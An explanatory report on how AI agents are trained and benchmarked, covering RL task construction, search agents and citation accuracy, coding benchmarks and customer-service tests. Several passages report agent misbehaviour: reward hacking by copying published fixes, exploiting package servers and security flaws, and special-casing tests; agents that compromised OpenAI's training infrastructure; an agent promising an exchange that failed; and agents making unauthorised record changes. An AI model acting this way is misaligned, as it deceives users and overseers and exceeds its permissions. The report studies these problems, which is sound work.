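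Many of the tasks come from public code repositories. A pull request, which is a proposed change to a project, often comes with a description of a bug and tests for the fix. To make a task, Xiaomi restores the code from before the change and gives the agent the description. If the description is inadequate, a language model writes a new one from the fix without revealing the solution. Some of the tests must fail on the old code and pass with the original fix, while others must pass on both versions. Xiaomi repeats this check eight times to find tests with unstable results. A coding agent then attempts the task four times, and another agent looks for wrong solutions that passed and correct ones that failed. DeepSeek has a similar process, in which a repair agent also adjusts tasks that are too easy or too hard.

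For office work, both companies build local imitations of business software, because real services are slow, limit the number of requests and can't easily be reset to the same starting state for every run. Xiaomi's imitations reproduce the original software's operations, data changes and error messages, and other agents fill them with consistent files and records. DeepSeek bases its imitations on usage data that employees and partners share voluntarily, and turns reported failures into new training tasks.

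*Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to build longer tasks from related tools. Software groups tools that work together into environments but keeps some links between the groups. It then follows these links from one tool to the next, executing each call and updating the data. The developers can derive a task and a way to check it from the resulting chain of calls, which is known to work.

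Customer-service tasks also need a customer, so Modecrua and colleagues had a language model play that role, and the agent had to ask it for missing details and respond to the answers. A model can also simulate the tools. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of DeepAgent, which is trained on simulated APIs because real ones are expensive and unstable. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes environments simulated by a model from those written as code. Code is easier to check and can return the same result every time, while a model can respond to calls that nobody planned for but may give inconsistent responses.

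Training a model with only one harness might teach it habits that don't work in others. Xiaomi trained a model with several simple harnesses and tested it on three others, including Codex and Claude Code. The average DeepSWE score on those three rose from about 50% to 66% during training.

### How a flawed checker teaches reward hacking

The objective includes the checker's score but not what the developer intended. Suppose that in two of eight repair runs, the agent copies the published fix from the internet, while six honest attempts fail. The copied solutions pass the tests and get +1.73, while the honest attempts get −0.58. The update makes copying more likely and honest work less likely, so the next group will probably contain more copying. This is how training produces reward hacking, which can also distort evaluations.

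Xiaomi found this behavior in its own training. One agent that had to fix a fault in the testing program pytest installed a newer version and read the corrected code. Other agents copied Matplotlib's latest source code or looked up the change that had fixed a Django bug. DeepSeek's agents took answers from servers that distribute software packages, and some exploited recently disclosed security flaws.

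Developers try to close these routes before training. Xiaomi deleted later versions of the code and leftover files that could reveal the answer, restricted network access, and had an agent search for remaining loopholes. The agent found many routes that were new to the company, so Xiaomi repeated the process until the agent found no more. During training, a grader gave confirmed hacks a score of zero, and they stayed below 2% of runs. The true share may be higher, since this figure includes only detected hacks.

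A checker can also be too narrow even when no copying is involved. When Xiaomi trained a model on test results alone, the model increasingly wrote code that hid errors, weakened validation or added special cases to try to pass the tests. When Xiaomi added a second grader that compared the successful solutions and favored the more precise ones, the model made smaller changes that were easier to maintain. Security tasks have a similar problem, because a complex program can crash in dozens of ways. Xiaomi accepts an attempt to reproduce a bug only if it causes the right type of crash in the right place.

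### Why training favors checkable work

Tests can score thousands of programs cheaply and consistently. Software tasks therefore made up 68% of Xiaomi's reinforcement learning, with 13% for visual design, 12% for general tool use, 4% for security and 3% for following information in the context. Few tasks in law, management or research have a comparable test, and agents do worse on work that depends on judgment.

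Language models can check some of this work. For office tasks, Xiaomi grades the result with a list of yes-or-no questions, using code to check database values and a model to judge the content. For visual design, a model compares several attempts at the same request. These judgments are less stable than test results, so Xiaomi repeats them and compares different judges to find ambiguous questions, although judges can agree and still be wrong.

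Xiaomi returns to a form of imitation for tasks where even this is too unreliable, such as scientific research or the development of long games. It trains a separate teacher model on demonstrations. The main model then starts partway through a demonstration and writes its own next turn, and the teacher's probabilities provide feedback on every token.

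## Searching the web and answering from sources

Short factual answers are easy to check, which makes search well suited to reinforcement learning. Search agents are now very good at finding obscure facts but less reliable at writing long reports, where the pages they cite often don't support the claims.

### One retrieval or many searches

The older way to connect a model to documents is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a collection with the user's question, puts the best passages into the context, and has the model answer. The model doesn't choose the query and can't search again if the passages are unhelpful.

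A search agent writes its own queries. It usually has one tool that returns a list of pages with short extracts, called snippets, and another that opens a page. After each observation, it can open a page, change the query or answer.

Suppose a user asks which physicist was born in what is now Poland, predicted in a doctoral thesis an effect that nobody observed until the laser existed, and later won a Nobel Prize for different work. Current models could probably answer from memory, but the question illustrates how an agent searches. Searching for the whole question at once might return a list of laureates born in Poland, including Marie Curie, Max Born and Isidor Rabi, and the model would have to guess among them. An agent can instead search for the most unusual clue first.

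| Query | What the results add | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Effect predicted in theory, first observed with a laser | Two-photon absorption, observed in 1961 | Who predicted it |
| Two-photon absorption predicted in doctoral thesis | Maria Goeppert Mayer, at Göttingen | Birthplace and prize |
| Maria Goeppert Mayer birthplace Nobel Prize | Born in Kattowitz, now Katowice in Poland; shared the 1963 physics prize for work on the atomic nucleus | Why some pages date the prediction to 1930 and others to 1931 |
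| Goeppert Mayer two-photon thesis publication date | The thesis dates from 1930 and the journal article from 1931 | Nothing |

The agent could not have written the second query at the start, because the name of the effect came from the first result. In the last step, it compares sources that seem to disagree and finds that they refer to different documents. It can then stop, because it has evidence for every clue.

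*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) compared the two approaches on 60 hard questions. The original Open Deep Research program wrote one query, opened the top result and answered from that page. It got every question wrong, as did research systems from Anthropic and Google. The improved version listed the question's constraints, split the question into smaller ones and searched for each in turn, adding new ones as it learned more. It answered six of the 60 correctly. It also put together its final answer differently, so repeated searching may not account for the whole gain.

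### Training a model to search

Repeated searching does not help a model that searches badly. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen models to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Each query returned the three best passages. A run earned a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matched the reference and 0 otherwise, with no separate credit for good queries.

The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of questions for the model with 7 billion parameters.

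| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Answering from memory | 18.1% |
| Repeated search by prompting alone (two methods) | 20.6% and 23.9% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6% |
| One retrieval before answering | 30.4% |
| Search-R1 | 43.1% |

Prompting the model to search repeatedly worked less well than giving it one set of passages. Repeated search did better only after training, which also taught the model to search more often. Part of the gain probably came from practice at answering such questions, since training without search helped too. When Jin and colleagues left the retrieved text unmasked during training, accuracy fell to 34.3%.

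Newer agents may need hundreds of searches in a run, which makes training on the live web slow and expensive. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues replaced the web with a local collection. A research agent explores a set of documents and writes questions, each with a way to check the answer. Software then simulates the queries an agent is likely to try and downloads matching pages once. This cut the cost of searches in training from $4,548 to $17.52, and the time each run spent waiting for results from 186 seconds to 0.8.

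When the agents then searched the real web, those trained in the simulation averaged 38.2%, compared with 35.4% for agents trained on live search and 27.5% for untrained ones. Chen and colleagues also found that training with a weaker search engine made agents more persistent and improved their results on the live web. Perhaps agents that find everything on their first attempt get little practice at rewriting queries.

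### BrowseComp

Their final model, with only 4 billion parameters, scored 44.6% on BrowseComp, a benchmark OpenAI introduced in 2025 with 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. According to Allabadi and colleagues, the question writers first chose a person, place or thing, then selected several properties that together identified it. To answer one question, a model must identify a short-lived 1990s television series whose stars included an actor born in Tennessee, a Caribbean immigrant, and an actor whose father spent more than three decades in law enforcement.

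Each clue fits many people, and no ordinary web page lists television series by the jobs of the actors' fathers. But a reader who knows the title can look up the cast and check each clue. The writers also made sure that another person could not answer the question within ten minutes, and that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research failed to answer it. This filtering lowered the initial scores of those models and similar ones.

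Most systems initially scored below 10% on BrowseComp, and the best, which used far more computation, reached about 50%. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a page that collects results, lists 51.5% for Deep Research, 54.9% for GPT-5 and 68.9% for ChatGPT agent, all from 2025.

By the summer of 2026, several systems had scored above 90%. The highest score in the table, 93.3%, comes from Anthropic's documentation as reproduced by R&D World (2026). The other scores come from OpenAI and from a ranking by Steel.dev, which also records how developers ran each system.

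| System | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Several agents | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Four parallel agents | 92.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | One agent | 91.5% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | Compaction at 300,000 tokens | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | One agent, 10 million tokens | 90.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | One agent, 10 million tokens | 88.0% |
| AREX-2 (open weights, 27 billion parameters) | Up to 1,500 turns | 84.0% |

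The ranking of the leading models means little. In a separate test by OpenRouter, Claude Opus 5 scored 89.0% (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 91.3%) with up to 25 search turns. That interval is wider than most of the gaps between the leading models, which also had different budgets. Some answers have leaked onto the public web and can turn up in search results, according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026). Scores have still risen a lot since 2025, and a model small enough to run on a single powerful computer now does far better than the first version of Deep Research.

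### From search results to a cited report

Many research questions have no single short answer. For example, one task in a recent benchmark is to assess Japan's market for elderly consumers from 2020 to 2050. A research agent plans the report, searches for evidence on each part, and keeps notes with the addresses of the pages it used. It then writes the report with links next to its claims. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Meituan's LongCat-DeepResearch, which plans the report, researches its sections independently and then edits them together. Other systems divide the research among a team of agents.

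A citation can go wrong whenever an agent passes on information. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces such errors to the agent that made them. In one case, a lead agent paraphrased a researcher agent's note about Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders but dropped the citation. In another, a researcher agent wrote that a $1 billion investment by the accounting firm PwC was about 0.5% of the firm's annual fee income. The page it cited did not contain that percentage, which came from two other documents that the agent had read but did not cite. The figure may be right, but a reader can't confirm it from the cited page.

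### Do the sources support the claims?

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured how common such problems are. They had 14 models use a web search tool to answer research questions with citations. Software extracted each claim with its citation and tried to open the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the claim's facts. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 judgments by hand to calibrate the fact check.

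| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Nearly all of the links work and most lead to a relevant page, but for several models that page supports the claim less than half the time. GPT-5.4 did worse than the older GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages may not apply to current agents.

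The method is also strict. A claim fails if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves the judge uncertain, so a claim that fails may still be true. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the model meant as its own analysis. The paper reports 130 questions, but the models' success rates are all consistent with a sample of 30, so each model may have answered far fewer than 130.

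Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models and found that the cited sources supported a smaller share of the claims when the models searched more.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper suggests that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. Longer research may also lead a model to make more specific claims, which are harder to support. The average drop in support of 42 percentage points depends heavily on the results at the lowest and highest numbers of tool calls, and answers based on two calls probably contain few citations. Between 10 and 100 calls, support fell by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

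A long search can help an agent find the one obscure fact that answers a BrowseComp question, and the agent can then discard everything else. A long search can also make a report less reliable, because the agent must track which page supports each of perhaps a hundred statements.

Wu and colleagues tested newer systems in November 2026, using 360 reports from nine research agents. Their judge checks selected claims that could change its assessment, rather than every citation. It opens the cited pages and searches for more evidence if necessary. The judge also compares reports in pairs, and it agreed with people's overall preferences on 69 of 80 pairs. ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 scored 93 out of 100 for meeting the requirements of the task, which is measured separately from the quality of its evidence.

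### Weak sources and missing evidence

A page can support a claim and still be wrong. None of the three checks in *Cited but Not Verified* measures whether a source is trustworthy, and search tools don't reliably put the best source first. Allabadi and colleagues noticed that repeating a query changed the order of the results, so their agent ran each query several times and read the pages that appeared most often. Repeating queries makes the choice of pages more stable, but it favors prominent pages over accurate ones. Comparing several pages doesn't help if they all contain the same copied mistake.

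Missing evidence is harder to notice than a bad citation, because a report can read well and have sound citations while leaving out the most important study. A judge needs a list of what the report should contain to detect the omission, which is why 669 of the 1,099 criteria in *CompareDR* concern whether a report covers what the user asked for. Experts need time to prepare such a list, and a user who asks a new question doesn't have one.

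### When the agent finds nothing

Sometimes a search fails, but a simple reward doesn't encourage a model to admit it. In Search-R1, answering "not found" earns zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with probability $q$ of being right earns $q$ on average, so guessing is always at least as good as admitting failure.

A developer could subtract a penalty $\lambda$ for each wrong answer. A guess would then be worth

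$$q - \lambda(1-q),$$

which is positive only if $q > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with $\lambda = 3$, only if it is more than 75% likely. But too high a penalty could teach the model to give up on questions that it could have answered with more searching.

BrowseComp does not test this choice well, because every question has an answer and a wrong guess scores the same as an admission of failure. An agent could score over 90% on it and still invent an answer when a user asks for a document that doesn't exist. Measuring that would require questions with no answer on the web, and confirming that a fact is nowhere online is much harder than checking one that is.

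## Running code and working on software

A computer can run a program and show whether it works, so code is much easier to check than a research report. Coding agents use this feedback while they work, and researchers use it to score the agents. The best agents now solve more than 90% of the tasks in tests built from past bug fixes and feature requests. They still fail most tasks in some newer tests, which use private company code or ask for a whole application.

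### What a coding agent works with

A coding agent usually works in a sandbox, where it can run commands without affecting the rest of the computer. Many sandboxes are containers, which have their own files and installed programs. The harness creates a new container from a stored image for each run, so every attempt starts from the same state. Deleting the container removes anything the agent broke. The developer decides how much memory and processing power the container gets and whether it can reach the internet.

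Isolation can fail. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on July 20 the company shut down the container service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions.

Inside the sandbox, the agent needs a command line, a way to edit files and a way to run the project's tests. Many projects also have a type checker, which finds mismatched kinds of data before the program runs, and a linter, which flags suspicious code. The agent can run the tests, type checker and linter from the command line.

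### Why code suits agents

When a Python program calls a function that doesn't exist, it stops with an error that includes the function's name, the file and the line number. The agent can go to that line and correct it. Tests can catch mistakes that don't stop the program, such as an invoice total that leaves out the tax. The results usually arrive within seconds or minutes, and bad edits are easy to undo, so the agent can try many times.

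A command line is also useful for work other than software, because spreadsheets, documents and survey results are files. An agent can write a short script that adds up the sales in fifty spreadsheets and puts the totals into a new document. But mistakes are harder to notice than in software, because a script that reads the wrong column can run without an error, and office files usually don't come with tests that would catch it.

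*ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday tasks based on real user requests, with messy files and conflicting data sources. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% at about one-sixth of the estimated token cost. Scores varied little between harnesses, from 42.9% for Claude Code to 45.2% for OpenClaw.

### How SWE-bench turns old repairs into tasks

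The best-known test of coding agents reuses problems that programmers have already solved. On GitHub, users report bugs and request features in posts called issues, and programmers propose code changes in pull requests. To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the new tests on the code before and after each change. They dropped tasks in which no test went from failing to passing, and tasks that caused installation or runtime errors. This left 2,294 tasks.

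For each task, the model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the repair. The average issue has 195 words, while the average project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, not counting tests. The programmers' repairs changed an average of 33 lines in 1.7 files, so finding where to make the change is much of the difficulty.

The scoring program applies the model's changes to the project and runs tests that the model never sees. Some of these tests failed before the original repair and passed after it. Others, a median of 51 per task, passed both before and after the repair, and they check that the model's changes haven't broken anything else. The model succeeds only if every test passes.

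In one task, Django, a toolkit for building websites, searched its database for a user even when it had no username. The original fix added two lines that skip the search in that case. A suitable hidden test would call the login function without a username and check that Django made no database queries. An agent could fix the bug with different code and still pass, because the test checks only what the program does.

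### From 2% to 95%

Claude 2 had the best score in the 2023 paper, solving 1.96% of tasks, but it did not work as an agent. Software chose files that shared words with the issue, and the model wrote its changes in a single response without running anything. At the setting used for this score, the software chose none of the files that needed changing in about 65% of tasks. Even when the researchers supplied exactly the right files, Claude 2 solved only 4.8% of tasks.

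GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, when it had to answer in one response. Letting it explore the code with the SWE-agent harness raised that to 18.0%.

Some of the original tasks were unfair, with vague descriptions or tests that rejected valid fixes. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task, and in August 2024 it published the 500 that remained as SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI then stopped reporting scores on the test, because many of the remaining failures came from flawed tests and the models had seen some of the solutions in training. Scores kept rising, and in June R&D World listed 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 95.0% for Claude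 Fable 5, both from Anthropic's own testing. The test no longer separates the leading models, because their scores are close to 100% and it is unclear what the last few points measure.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI had released it in 2025 with harder tasks, also taken from the history of real projects. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a public set of 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. A second set uses private code that models are unlikely to have seen. Early results from Scale Labs suggest that this mattered. GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks but only 14.9% of the private ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%.

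The best public score then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Anthropic reported the latest score, 93.0%, for Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro* describes this score as an average of five trials at maximum effort in Anthropic's standard set-up, with no harness named.

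Scores on Scale AI's own leaderboard are much lower. Scale AI runs every model in the same harness, and Muse Spark 1.1 led on September 14 with 61.5%, according to Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*. The 93.0% score came from a different model in a different harness, so the gap doesn't show how much either difference contributes.

Other benchmark developers have stopped taking tasks from past bug fixes. DeepSWE uses real projects, but people write new problems and tests for them, so no published solution exists when the benchmark is created. The solutions need about 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-bench Pro. In mid-2026, *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reported that GPT-5.5 ranked first with 70% when run with mini-SWE-agent.

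### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work. Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute launched it in May 2025 with 80 tasks, including data analysis, network configuration and security problems. Each task has a recipe for building a container, an instruction, a reference solution and a set of tests. One early task gives the agent an unfamiliar encryption program with its manual and asks it to encrypt a file. The tests check only the final state of the container, so the agent can use any commands that produce the right result.

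Terminal-Bench 3.0, from July 2026, added more work outside programming, such as producing a music score, an engineering design or a formal proof. The Terminal-Bench team also moved the scoring to a separate container, where the agent can't tamper with it. Agents have internet access in these tasks but are told not to look for solutions or hints.

| Version | Model | Harness | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
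| 2.1 | GPT-5.5 | Codex | May 2026 | 83.4% |
| 2.1 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | June 2026 | 83.1% |
| 3.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | July 2026 | 34.4% |
| 3.0 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | July 2026 | 33.8% |
| 4.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | October 2026 | 64.8% |
| 4.0 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Code | October 2026 | 61.8% |
| 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra | Codex | October 2026 | 58.2% |
| 4.0 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Codex | October 2026 | 58.2% |

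The scores for version 4.0 come from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, and most have margins of error of about three points. Running the whole test cost about $4,700 with Opus 5.5 and $600 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

Better models account for only part of the rise in scores from Terminal-Bench 3.0 to version 4.0. Claude Opus 5 scored 42.7% on version 3.0 and 53.9% on version 4.0. Between the two versions, the Terminal-Bench team gave every task a time limit of eight hours, revised about 20 tasks and removed eight, leaving 66. The latest models always solved two of the removed tasks, while others had public solutions or technical faults.

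The harness can also affect scores. On the official leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, a harness with only a command line. The gap is smaller for Claude Fable 5, which scores 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2.

Results also vary between testers. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0* puts Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. Snorkel AI gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 60.9% on the same version. The current version is 4.1. In November, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* listed Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 in joint first place at 65.8%, without naming the harnesses.

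### A compiler written by 16 agents

These tests mostly involve separate tasks, but agents can also build large programs. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes a project in early 2026 in which 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a C compiler from scratch in the programming language Rust. A compiler translates a program's source code into instructions for a processor, and much basic software is written in the language C.

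Building the compiler took two weeks, according to Fanatical Futurist's *16 Claude Code agents built a new C compiler* (2026). The project used nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions and $20,000 of computing at Anthropic's public prices, or about $10 per session, not counting Carlini's own time.

The finished compiler has 100,000 lines of code. It can build Linux 6.9 for three types of processor and compile the databases SQLite, Postgres and Redis. Analytics Vidhya's *Claude Agents Just Built a Fully Functioning C Compiler* adds that the compiler passed a large part of the "torture test" suite for GCC, a standard C compiler. The suite contains difficult cases that tend to expose faults.

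The compiler also has defects that Carlini could not fix. For example, it lacks a 16-bit compiler for x86 processors, the type in most desktop computers (sahilds1, 2026, *Link*). Linux needs 16-bit code to start on those machines, so another compiler has to supply that part.

The agents wrote the code without active supervision, but Carlini chose the goal and built the harness, the environment, the tests and the feedback that kept them working. The choice of project also helped, because C has detailed published standards and decades of existing programs to test with. These gave the agents many more ready-made checks than they would have had for a new product.

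Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM and the programming language Swift, reviewed the result and was generally impressed. According to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026), Lattner thinks AI is automating implementation, and that this makes design and long-term maintenance more important.

Other long projects had a similar division of labor. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that a team at OpenAI built over five months without writing any code by hand. The team estimates that this took about a tenth of the usual time.

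| Project | What people supplied | What agents did |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler, two weeks | The goal, harness, tests and feedback | Wrote the compiler |
| Choi's design tool, 25 hours | The specification, constraints and working instructions | Planned the milestones, wrote the code, ran the checks and fixed failures |
| OpenAI product, five months | Direction throughout the project | Wrote the product, its tests, its documentation and the team's internal tools |

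Wilson Lin's team at the coding company Cursor used more agents. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that thousands worked on a web browser for a week and made the vast majority of the changes. The team expected imperfections and did not intend the browser for outside use.

### What agents finish and where they fail

Current agents routinely finish small, clearly described changes in popular programming frameworks. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 21 real tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building web applications, and ran each model three times on each task. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of its 63 runs and solved 20 of the tasks at least once. The median run took 5.4 minutes, and the average cost was about $1.20. Agents are also good at diagnosing technical faults. One team at OpenAI used to hold regular sessions to help researchers with broken experiments, but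 attendance fell so far in 2026 that the team stopped holding them.

Agents do much worse on a company's private code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks, such as correcting a billing system or moving customers to a new one, where the agent has to learn the company's rules from its code. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code had the best result in September, at 38.8%. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but this result is far below the 92% on Rails.

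Building whole applications is also difficult for agents. SWE Marathon tests agents on projects such as building working copies of existing web products. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code had the best result in the original tests, solving 26% of the tasks, according to ZenML. The agents failed most tasks despite using an average of 31 million tokens per attempt. Opus 4.8 dates from May 2026, so newer models may do better.

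Agents also often write code that works but is poorly designed. Senior SWE-Bench scores whether the code works and how well it is designed, using a judge and written criteria for the design. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports that in July GPT-5.5 produced working solutions for 56.8% of the tasks, but solutions that also met the design standard for only 15.9%. Claude Fable 5 produced working solutions for fewer tasks (46.5%) but met both standards on more of them (29.1%). By November, Claude Opus 5.5 had raised the best score for working, well-designed solutions to 39.3%.

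Longer tasks still tend to need a person's help. OpenAI examined its researchers' use of coding agents on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In more than half of the successful cases, someone had to step in at least once.

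## Using business APIs and operating a screen

Much office work ends with a change to a record, such as a refunded order or a rebooked flight. An agent can make the change through an application programming interface (API), which is a set of functions that a business offers to other software, or by operating the same screens the staff use. Agents now complete most short tasks either way, but even the best fail about half the tasks or more on tests with long procedures.

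### Changing records under a policy

A customer-service agent usually has functions that read records, functions that change them, and a written policy on when it may use each. The agent has to choose the right function, get missing facts from the customer, and make its calls in the right order, because one change can rule out another.

Suppose a shop accepts only one exchange request per order and then locks the order. A customer writes that a pair of shoes is too small. The agent confirms the customer's identity, finds the next size and calls the exchange function. The customer then asks to swap a black lamp from the same order for a brass one, but the system rejects the second request. The agent still promises the customer that both replacements are on their way, although the system accepted only the shoe exchange.

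| Order record | Correct final state | State after this run |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Exchange requested | Exchange requested |
| Shoes | Exchange size 8 for size 9 | Exchange size 8 for size 9 |
| Lamp | Exchange black for brass | No exchange |

The customer may leave satisfied, but the brass lamp the agent promised will never arrive. An apology would have been better than a false promise, but the record would still be wrong. Before making the API call, the agent needed to ask whether the customer wanted to exchange anything else.

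### How τ-bench scores a conversation

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched τ-bench in June 2024 to test this kind of work. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent gets a policy and a set of tools. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent succeeds only if the final database matches the one correct state and its messages include all the information the task requires, which software checks by searching for the expected text.

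Let $x_T$ be the database at the end of the run, $x^*$ the correct database and $F$ the set of required facts. The score is

$$R = \mathbf{1}[x_T = x^*] \cdot \prod_{f \in F} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ appears in the agent's messages}],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. One wrong record makes the whole score zero, however polite the conversation was. If the policy forbids what the customer wants, the correct final state may be the same as the starting state. An agent that does nothing can then pass, unless the task also requires it to give some information.

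The original test has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom company whose simulated customers have their own tools. If a customer has no mobile data abroad, the agent can enable roaming on the account, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on the phone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49% of these tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 34%. Success rates were about 20 percentage points higher when the agent controlled the phone directly, so guiding the customer accounted for much of the difficulty.

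### A bank with 698 documents

Leading models now regularly score above 80% on the airline, retail and telecom tasks, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. The 97 newer banking tasks in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) are much harder because the bank's rules are spread over 698 documents and the agent has to find the relevant ones first. The agent starts with 14 tools and can learn of 51 more only by reading the documents that mention them. On average, a task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents.

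In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card. Given the card's transaction history, the rules for that card require the agent to cancel it instead, so an agent that freezes the card leaves the wrong record.

GPT-5.2 had the best score in March 2026, at 25.5%, and Sierra later reported 37.4% for GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now puts Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. Those gaps are too small to rank the three models. Different testers produced the earlier and later scores, so differences in set-up may explain some of the rise.

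Even when Shi and colleagues gave agents the necessary documents at the start, the best score was only 39.7%, for Claude Opus 4.5. Sierra found that weaker agents tend to search once and rely on what they found, while stronger ones search again when the customer mentions something new. GPT-5.5 needed 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2. Many models also made the right changes but then made others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer needed only a replacement card.

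Tasks are harder for agents to complete by voice. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* reports that text agents with reasoning solved about 85% of a set of customer-service tasks. Voice agents solved 31–51% with clean audio and 26–38% with realistic noise and interruptions. They often misheard a name or email address, so they could not confirm the caller's identity and continue with the task.

Some failures are caused by errors in the test. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the key or contradictory policies. Sierra has since corrected tasks in all three older sets. The simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues measured an error rate of 40% for the retail customer, including 12% critical errors. For the telecom customer, whose tools limit what it can do, the rates were 16% and 6%. *Mind the Sim2Real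 Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with the same agent and scoring, and found that they behaved differently from the simulator.

### Jobs that cross several systems

Each τ-bench task involves one company's database, but an agent connected through the Model Context Protocol may need many services. Moving an employee to another office, for example, can involve personnel records, equipment orders and building access. EnterpriseOps-Gym, a test from the software company ServiceNow, covers workflows in eight business domains. The agent makes live tool calls, and the scorer checks the final state of the databases.

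AutomationBench uses simulated versions of online business applications. In the version run by Artificial Analysis, the score is the share of a task's objectives that the agent completes without violating a guardrail. An agent that meets three of four objectives without a violation would get 75%, while τ-bench would give it zero. Partial credit shows how far an agent got, but a business may still have to find and complete the missing step.

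### Operating a screen

To operate a screen, the model needs to process images as well as text. The harness sends it a screenshot, and the model returns a mouse or keyboard action:

```json
{"name": "computer", "arguments": {"action": "click", "x": 640, "y": 92}}
```

The harness performs the click the model requested, takes another screenshot and calls the model again. Correcting a customer's address in an old desktop program might take eight passes through this loop.

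| Pass | The model receives a screenshot of | The model returns |
|---|---|---|
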